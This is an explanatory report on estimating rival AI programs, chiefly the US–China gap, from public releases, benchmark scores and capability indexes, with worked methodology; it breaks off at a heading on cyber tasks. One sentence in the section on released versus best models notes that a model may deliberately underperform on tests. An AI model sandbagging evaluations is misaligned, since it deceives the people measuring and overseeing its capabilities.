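# What public model releases and benchmarks reveal about rival AI programs

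## What can an outsider see of a rival's AI program?

Governments and companies that compete in artificial intelligence want to know how far their rivals have got, and much of the evidence is public. Developers sell access to their models, publish test results and research papers, advertise jobs and buy computer chips. Some put whole models on the internet for anyone to download. Analysts who piece such material together practise open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, officially defines OSINT in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific need of the intelligence services. Commercially available information includes things an analyst has to buy, such as satellite images or a chatbot subscription.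 OSINT is unrelated to open-source software, though people in AI easily confuse the two because they often call downloadable models "open source" too.

A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run and test it on their own machines. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date, and the public frontier is the set of the most capable models that developers have released by then. In mid-November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute, so they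 marked the public frontier by that measure. No public ranking can establish whether they were also the most capable models in existence.

Most rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### The contrast with a bomb program

States hide their nuclear weapons, so outsiders have to estimate the stock from indirect evidence. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate it at about 620 warheads. They use satellite images, videos of military parades and official statements, and check the result against China's estimated stock of bomb material, roughly 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium. The count depends heavily on assumptions. To reach the Pentagon's figure of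 more than 600, they must assign up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos. Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of current stocks. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s. Outsiders also have less and less evidence to work from. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, find that nuclear states are generally becoming more secretive, and the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces expired in February 2026.

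AI developers usually gain money or reputation by letting strangers use their models, which gives outsiders a way to test a rival's work directly. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that US government testers evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which they could do because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the model's weights. A nuclear state would not give a rival a warhead to examine. Outsiders still have to estimate the chips, electricity and skilled people that limit what an AI program can build next, much as they have to estimate the plutonium that limits a bomb program. The AI analyst's job is harder in one respect, because a judgment about the best AI model can be out of date within months, whereas a warhead counted this year will probably still exist next year.

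### The main analysts

Four organisations come up again and again in the published work.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, now runs its own tests of new models and keeps databases on the computing power, hardware and data centres behind them, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University writes for national security policymakers, and CSET's *Who We Are* describes how its data scientists and analysts work through foreign-language and technical material. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science and technology department, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Companies let it test leading models before release, but this testing is not open-source work, and outsiders can see only what the institute publishes.

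The fourth is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and tests both American models and those of adversaries. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes the state of international competition. The page's title is the center's new name, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was already using on October 12, 2026. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses the old name. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) it has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August. If the center doesn't resume publishing, the public will lose one of its few official sources of assessments of Chinese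 models.

### The kinds of open evidence

Analysts want to know what a rival program's models can do now, how fast they are improving, what resources support them, whether armed forces use them, and what the people in charge intend. No single type of evidence is enough to answer all of these questions.

| Evidence | What an outsider gets from it | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run with any test and any tools | Present capability |
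| Paid access | Answers from a closed model, on terms the developer can change | Present capability |
| Scores the developer publishes | Results under conditions the developer chose | Present capability; pace, across several releases |
| Public leaderboards | Many models side by side on one test | Relative position; pace |
| Research papers | Methods, authors and their employers, sometimes the computing power used | Pace; resources; military use |
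| Hiring | The skills a developer lacks and the size of its staff | Resources; intention |
| Procurement notices | What ministries and armed forces want to buy | Military use; intention |
| Chips and data centres | How much computing a developer can call on | Resources; likely future pace |

Released weights are the best evidence of capability, since a tester can repeat an experiment as often as necessary without the developer watching or interfering. They reveal almost nothing about military use, because they carry no record of who has installed them. An analyst studying the army therefore needs other evidence, such as who writes the research papers. CSET has examined Chinese-language AI research whose authors listed the People's Liberation Army, the armed police or the Ministry of Public Security as their employer. It has also examined 642 reports that science diplomats at Chinese embassies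 and consulates filed between 2015 and 2020, to see which foreign technologies Beijing most wanted and from where. Those reports are good evidence of what officials hoped to acquire, but not of what Chinese engineers can already build.

Computing power is the obvious resource to count. Epoch AI estimates how the world's leading AI chips are distributed among major owners and how much computing the leading developers rent or use, all measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it more promising to follow the chips than to hunt for secret data centres. Few companies take part in making advanced chips, so there are few places to watch. Satellite pictures, the natural tool for finding missile silos, seem less useful here because a hidden data centre may be hard to find and developers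 are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart are writing about treaty inspectors, who would have far more access than an analyst working from public sources, but their reasoning applies to the analyst too.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that governments track individual experts and notice when someone drops out of public view or stops publishing, since absence can also be evidence. This signal is easy to misread because a researcher who falls silent may have joined a secret project or taken a job at a company that does not publish.

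Kristensen and colleagues warn that governments and outside experts build on each other's nuclear estimates, sometimes without the reader noticing, until a single guess looks like a consensus. All of the public evidence about AI programs is open to the same problem. A developer announces a score, a leaderboard copies it, a newspaper cites the leaderboard, and a policy paper cites the newspaper. All four sources then rest on one piece of evidence, the developer's own claim.

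### Released model, best model, program

Arguments about who is ahead often conflate three different things. One is how a released model performs. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, for example, it tested only the model that Z.ai had made public in June 2026. Experiments can establish how that model does on a given test, but the score will be too high if the model saw the questions during training, and too low if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

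Z.ai may have had a stronger model running in-house on the same day, and no test of the public model could have ruled that out. A good result therefore sets only a lower bound on the developer's ability. Barnett and Scher point out that researchers do not know how to put an upper bound on the abilities of even a model they have access to, and that a developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose.

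Differences in how long developers wait to release a finished model also make comparisons harder. Suppose two developers release equally strong models on the same day, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other six months earlier. The models will score the same on public tests, although the second developer has had five more months to work on a successor.

A developer's program consists of the people, chips, money, data and know-how it uses to make one model after another. What the developer could do next depends more on these than on its latest release. Barnett and Scher list what a government would need to find out to measure the American lead. They ask how good the Chinese models are, and separately ask about the companies: how much computing power and capital they have, how strong their teams are, how easily they can get good training data, how much they depend on Western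 research and infrastructure, and whether regulation holds them back.

A strong model is weak evidence on most of these points, because its developer may have trained it partly on the outputs of a rival's better model (distillation) and may struggle to go further alone. Outsiders can also underestimate a company with an unimpressive product, which may be filling a data centre that will matter a year later.

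When the rival is a country, its AI program also includes any unreleased work by its armed forces and state laboratories. Barnett and Scher treat visibility into such projects as a separate problem. They list public information as one way to approach it, along with spies, intercepted communications and whistleblower programs, and they think governments would do much of this work best.

"China is behind" can mean that the best model a Chinese company has released scores below the best American one, that Chinese laboratories have no better unreleased models, or that they lack the means to catch up. Public tests give direct evidence only for the first claim, which can be true even if the other two are false.

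### Who watches whom

Most published work is about China and comes from the United States, partly because there is demand for it there. Barnett and Scher observe that a strategy of staying ahead requires some measure of the lead, though they consider racing for such a lead highly dangerous, and CAISI's remit explicitly covers adversaries' systems. Supply also matters, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release weights that American testers can examine at leisure, and Epoch AI has a policy of publishing nearly everything it does. There are probably many Chinese assessments of American AI, but many of their readers are likely to be officials, who have little reason to share them.

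China has a large system for tracking foreign technology. A CSET study from around the start of 2021 traced it to statutes of 1958 and counted some 100,000 workers, including collectors of open material, analysts and field operatives. More than a dozen professional journals serve them. By CSET's account, the system helped China develop its nuclear weapons, so even a highly secret program drew in part on what other countries had published. CSET also noted that Chinese has one word, *qingbao*, for both "information" and "intelligence", which may help explain why officials there do not regard public sources as second best. CSET argued that Chinese intelligence work started from open sources, while American agencies used them mainly to support secret reporting.

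That last contrast needs updating, at least on paper. The US strategy for 2024–2026 calls OSINT "the INT of first resort", and CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT* repeats the phrase. "INT" is professional shorthand for a branch of intelligence collection. It is less clear whether American budgets and habits reflect that priority.

CSET's study, like most of what outsiders know about the Chinese effort, covers science and technology in general rather than AI releases. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that China's military uses open sources to study foreign weapons, doctrine, science and technology. According to CSET, a state-funded platform named Supermind aims to monitor millions of scientists and researchers worldwide and identify breakthroughs for industrial and military use. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Newsweek that it was logical for such databases to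 appear in both countries, given their competition.

Press coverage clearly shows Chinese interest in AI models themselves. On October 9, 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Calculating that figure requires scores for the American models.

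## How do analysts turn test scores into a gap in months?

China Daily's 3 percent is a difference between scores, which means little unless one knows the test. In results that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. Almost any weaker model would also have scored close to zero on the competition problems, and so would have looked as capable as GPT-4.

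To estimate a gap in months, analysts first measure each model's ability on a scale that doesn't depend on which tests it took. Then they find when the leader first reached the follower's current ability. Both steps involve choices, some of which change the estimated gap by several months.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The scale comes from school testing, where a pupil who gets 60 percent on a hard paper may be stronger than one who gets 80 percent on an easy paper. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts how psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. IRT estimates both from the answers alone. A question that strong pupils miss is probably hard, and a pupil who gets hard questions right is probably strong. Since each estimate depends on the others, a computer adjusts them all together until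 the predicted pattern of right and wrong answers matches the real one as closely as possible.

With AI, the models are the pupils and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The "one parameter" is difficulty, the only way tasks can differ in this formula.

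The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities. The formula therefore relies on the strong assumption that the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

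CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

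The fourteenfold figure applies to single tasks, and the two models look much closer on whole benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and V4 scored 74 percent, so the ratio of their odds is only about 1.5. This is partly because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which bring their average scores closer. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and GPT-5.5's lead is likely smaller on this kind of work than on others, contrary to the assumption.

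The fit determines the abilities and difficulties, but CAISI sets the weights by hand. It gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Of the nine benchmarks in the results for V4, three were mathematics contests and only one, ARC-AGI-2, tested abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 carried about as much weight as the three contests together. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted 15 benchmarks instead of 16, and none of them tested abstract reasoning. "Overall capability" therefore meant something slightly different in the two evaluations, and their scores aren't strictly comparable.

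### A slope for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with a model's score on a whole benchmark, not with single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150 the order reverses, with 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. To climb from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

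A steep benchmark is thus good at ranking models near its own difficulty but almost useless for other models, which all score near 0 or near 100. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off test designers face. Questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow range, and varying the difficulty widely extends that range but leaves so few questions at each level that the results are noisy.

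No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2023, so the ECI joins many of them through the models they share. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini got 91 percent on GSM8K and 7 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, which shows that the second test is much harder. GPT-5 got 87 percent on OTIS Mock AIME and 25 percent on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder still. Links like these put a small 2023 model that got 17 percent on GSM8K on the same scale as GPT-5, although none of the three tests could measure both well. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. The technical paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, though the index belongs to Epoch alone.

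CAISI weights domains equally, while the ECI weights benchmarks through a fit that estimates each benchmark's slope and noise, so benchmarks that separate models cleanly count for more. People still choose which benchmarks go in, and the ECI doesn't balance them by domain, so a pool with many mathematics tests will produce an index that leans towards mathematics. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

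The ECI scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI lead can't be turned into a single odds ratio, as a CAISI lead can, because the effect of a point varies by benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person.

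### Counting back the days

With both countries' models on one scale, Epoch AI measures the gap for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. The gap is the time between those two dates. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

For example, on December 1, 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.28, by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In early April 2025, the leading American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored lower, at 144.03. On April 16, OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.76. That is 1.48 points above Qwen3-Max, which is outside the tolerance. The gap is therefore the 229 days from April 16 to December 1, or about seven and a half months.

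With a tolerance of one and a half points instead of one, Qwen3-Max would have counted as o3's equal and the gap would have been less than six months.

New data can have the same effect. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, which changes old scores. In the scores it used in September 2026, the best Chinese model on December 1, 2025 was DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out that day. Its score had risen from 144.60 to 146.47, within a point of o3's new score of 147.06. The first American model more than a point ahead was now o3-pro, at 147.51, which OpenAI released on June 10, 2025. The same rule therefore gives a gap of 174 days, or 5.7 months, for the same date. But o3-pro exceeds the one-point tolerance by only 0.04 points. If it had fallen just short, the next model to qualify would have been GPT-5, released on August 7, and the gap would have been less than four months.

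A gap measured on a single day is therefore unreliable. Epoch AI's headline figure of seven months is an average over every day since 2023, which evens out many of these accidents. But the tolerance still shortens the gap whenever a leading model is only slightly ahead.

### What counts as catching up

A fixed tolerance of one point also doesn't account for the uncertainty in each score. The 90 percent interval for Qwen3-Max in the December 2025 data ran from about 140 to 153, so the difference between its score and o3's was small compared with that uncertainty.

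Epoch AI used a rule that accounts for uncertainty when it compared open-weight and closed models in May 2026. That comparison is close to a Chinese–American one, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the American frontier has been closed. The rule estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 percent of the refits, because the closed model is then not significantly better.

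Under this rule, open models trailed by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. If an open model counts as caught up only when its own score is strictly higher, the same models and data give an average of six months.

Both definitions are defensible, but the lenient one, "not significantly worse", is easier to satisfy when a model has few test results, because its interval is then wide and overlaps with more recent leaders. In Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, six points below GPT-5, but its interval reaches 157.8. Under the 5 percent rule, it would have counted as level with GPT-5 on the day of its release, for a gap of zero. So a rival can look closer simply because its models have not been tested much. Analysts who want to avoid underestimating a rival may accept that bias, but readers of the resulting figure should know about it.

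Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain gives an estimate in months that doesn't depend on a rule for when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. It also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. At that pace, 8 points take just under seven months, and the interval runs from six months to about nine and a half. This supports the stricter rule's estimate of six months better than the lenient rule's four.

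The division is approximate because the 8 points come from the May fit and the 14 points a year from the September one. In the May scores, the frontier rose from 142.8 with o1 in December 2024 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 12 points a year, which would make the gap nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth at about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would make the gap a little over six months.

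A gap in months also depends on the leader's speed. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so 8 points would have taken 16 months. The gap in months can shrink because the leader sped up, even if the follower is no closer in ability.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Policymakers often want the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. For example, an official deciding whether a lead will last through a two-year programme needs the forward-looking gap. The two are easy to confuse because both are in months.

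The backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's past pace, while the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's future pace. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace. If the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 14 a year, the backward-looking gap is about seven months. The forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, is almost ten months if the follower gains 10 points a year and less than five if it gains 20.

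The two can differ widely. When o3 came out on April 16, 2025, the best Chinese model by Epoch AI's September 2026 scores was DeepSeek-R1, at 139.7. OpenAI's o1 had been the first American model to beat that score by more than a point, on December 17, 2024, so the backward-looking gap was four months. But no Chinese model came within a point of o3 until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. That was nearly seven months after o3's release, while a forecast based on the four-month gap would have put it in August. The first Chinese model to beat o3 outright was Kimi K2.5, on January 27, 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

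Most published figures are backward-looking, because analysts can calculate them from past releases. A forward-looking figure is a forecast, which analysts can check only later.

### Releases come in steps

The backward-looking gap grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, then falls suddenly when a new model raises the top Chinese score, even though its developer may have worked on it for months. The longest gap that Epoch AI recorded was 14 months, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Chinese developers were presumably improving their models throughout that period, but that progress couldn't appear in the public record of top scores.

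The leader's scores also rise in steps, so there may never have been an American model with exactly the follower's score. Analysts can bracket the date of equal ability by finding the last leading American model that scored lower and the first that scored higher. The date then lies between those two releases. Or they can draw a trend line through the leader's successive records and find when it reached the follower's score. The two methods can give different results, as they do for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16, 2026 and has an ECI of 152.0.

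| Method | American date of equal ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's match to a similar model, GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Bracket, first better model (Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1) | November 18, 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Bracket, last worse leader (GPT-5 Pro, 150.3) | October 7, 2025 | 8.3 months |
| Epoch AI's trend line | About September 26, 2025 | 8.6 months |

CAISI based its match on different tests, so only the last three rows isolate the effect of the method. The trend line gives an earlier date than either end of the bracket because American releases that autumn scored slightly below the line.

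Bracketing uses only models that really existed and doesn't estimate what lies between them, but the bracket can be wide when the leader releases rarely. A trend line uses many releases at once, so each new one changes the result less, but it assumes steady progress and depends on where the analyst starts the line. CAISI fits a straight line for each country by least squares, the standard method of minimising squared errors, using only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. It starts from o1, which it treats as the point when frontier models began to support reasoning. Starting in 2023 would include the slower years before reasoning models and flatten the line, so the same difference in ability would convert to more months.

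Individual models also fall above and below the trend line. For late September 2025, Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new frontier model runs from 149.3 to 155.6. At 14 points a year, that range equals more than five months of progress. A trend-based gap stated to the nearest tenth of a month is therefore far too precise. For a single model, the public scores support little more precision than a range such as "six to nine months."

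### When one number is not enough

Every method so far depends on the assumption that one number can represent a model's ability. Epoch AI calls this the core assumption of its index and compares the number to a chess player's rating. A single number works well if models that do better on one kind of test generally do better on the others. Models can still be better at some things than others, as long as their strengths and weaknesses follow roughly the same pattern.

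This method fails for specialised models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. In a less extreme case, a model might match a typical ECI 160 model on mathematics tests but have a general score of only 155. At 14 points a year, that five-point difference equals about four months. If a country's developers concentrate on mathematics and code, their measured distance from the frontier will depend on how many mathematics and coding tests the analyst includes.

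Analysts can fit a separate scale for each field, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. Each scale is then based on fewer tests, so it is noisier. CAISI fitted a separate cyber scale for GLM-5.2 and found a shorter gap than on its overall scale. Overall, the model performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. In cyber, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old. The shorter gap is more relevant to someone worried about AI-assisted hacking.

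## Why do published estimates of the US–China gap disagree?

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese AI eight months, two to three months, or 3 percent behind American AI. The eight-month estimate came from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying the gap had narrowed to two or three months. The same article cited the 3 percent figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, and a figure of 2.7 percent for March from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) had reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June.

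Two more estimates cover only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. One comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and the other from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

| Estimate | Date | Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About the start of 2026 | ECI | Best Chinese and best US model, averaged since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
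| Stanford, in China Daily | March 2026 | Percentage difference | Top model of each country | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | IRT scale, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | June 2026 | Percentage difference | Chinese and US models | 6% |
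| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | Leading open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Percentage difference | Top Chinese and US models | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | ECI for cyber tasks only | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI published its seven-month average before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. Kimi K2.5 did so in late January 2026, so the average covers almost none of the models used in the other estimates.

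Most of these estimates could be right at the same time, because they compare different models on different tests and use different units.

### Percentages and months

The percentage gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are used, even when the tester and the two models are the same. In CAISI's July results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 91.6 percent on five science and mathematics benchmarks and GPT-5.5 averaged 93.9 percent, a relative gap of 2.5 percent. On the four cyber and software benchmarks, they averaged 44.4 and 67.6 percent, a relative gap of 34 percent.

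Percentage gaps also tend to shrink over time, even if the follower never catches up, because most benchmarks have a maximum score. Suppose both countries gain 14 ECI points a year and the follower stays 8 points behind, a lag of about seven months. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the leader might score 73 percent and the follower 55, a gap of 25 percent of the leader's score. A year later they would score 92 and 83, and the gap would be 9 percent. After another year they would score 98 and 95, and the gap would be under 3 percent, even though the lag would still be about seven months.

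Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from about 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May, 6 in June and 3 by October. Neither news outlet explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates it, though ChinaTechNews.com mentions the rankings of LiveBench, a public leaderboard. On a benchmark twice as steep as the one in the example, the percentage gap would shrink from 9 to 3 in about five months even if the lag stayed constant. Chinese models may well have caught up somewhat over the summer, but the falling percentage can't establish that. The two sources also disagree with each other. Stanford's figure for March is 2.7 percent, while Bloomberg Intelligence's figures from before and after that month are at least three times as large.

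Measuring the gap in months keeps it from shrinking just because a test has become easy, but it doesn't show how much ability separates the two sides. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, model scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At a steady pace, a seven-month gap on that test would amount to about 36 percentage points, while on a nearly solved test it might amount to two or three.

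### Chinese models and open-weight models

Most of the rows that give a gap in months compare open-weight models with closed ones, which can give a different result from comparing countries. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months, less than half its seven-month average for Chinese models. Meta's Llama models were open-weight but American, so in earlier years they shortened the open-weight lag without shortening China's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was Chinese but closed, so it counts only in the country comparison. The rule for counting months probably mattered too, since the three-month lag corresponded to 7 ECI points, or about six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

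By mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the two comparisons were nearly the same, though small differences in dates remained. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 but planned to publish the weights on July 27. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it strengthened the safeguards. An eleven-day delay makes little difference to an eight-month lag, but it is about a quarter of a six-week one.

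UK AISI tracks open weights because nobody can withdraw a model or monitor its users once a developer has published its weights. The lag is therefore roughly the time that defenders have to prepare.

### Kimi K3, from near parity to eleven months

Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged behind American models ran from a few weeks to almost a year. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, placed K3 first in front-end web coding. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) contrasted these results with earlier estimates of a six- to twelve-month gap.

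In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's list. Twelve tested vision, 12 agentic work (tasks that take a model many steps), eight coding, and only three knowledge and reasoning. The list had no cyber, biology or chemistry tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Epoch AI ran itself, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 concluded that K3 matched the American frontier in coding, which Moonshot's results support, but not in general.

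scaling01 then worked out K3's lag in several ways, using the ECI and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (central estimate 1.5) |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
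| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Preliminary ECI, looking forward to Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

Among the backward-looking figures, the choice of index made the most difference. Switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI added three to four months, while switching from neighbouring models to trend lines added about one. The general pattern extends beyond K3 to GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to compare GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and found a lag of 3.4 months, well below the six to nine months that other methods give for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when Fable 5 scored 60, which put it 15 percent behind.

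Artificial Analysis gives agentic work and short coding problems 58 percent of the weight in its index, and K3 was strong at both. scaling01 estimated how much this helped K3 by predicting its ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, since the two indexes are closely related across earlier models. A straight line fits badly because the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100 and the ECI has no upper limit. scaling01 therefore applied a logit transform to the Artificial Analysis scores, which cut the average error by 37 percent. The formula gave K3 a predicted ECI of 158.3, but its results on Epoch AI's and Moonshot's benchmarks gave 155.5, which is 2.8 points lower and equal to more than two months of frontier progress. K3 was probably better at what Artificial Analysis tests than at other things, although 155.5 was within the prediction's margin of error.

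The preliminary ECI may have been biased in the opposite direction. scaling01 calculated it from about ten benchmarks, most of which tested mathematics, science or factual knowledge. The score's 90 percent interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2, so the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months is much less exact than it looks. Matching the ends of that interval to American models in Epoch AI's May scores gives a lag of roughly three to seven months. That range rules out parity in general ability, but it doesn't show whether K3 had narrowed the usual gap.

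Percentage gaps between ECI scores are meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. K3's 155.5 is less than 3 percent below Fable 5's 160, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be more than 7 percent.

scaling01 prefers trend lines but concedes that they could be unfair to K3 if it marked a real break from earlier Chinese progress. The eleven-month figure relies on them most. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months later. Moonshot's own trend line gets there by December 23, 2026, which would make the forward-looking gap about eight and a half months. The gap thus depends on whether the forecast follows a whole country or its fastest-improving developers.

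### The lag in cyber tasks

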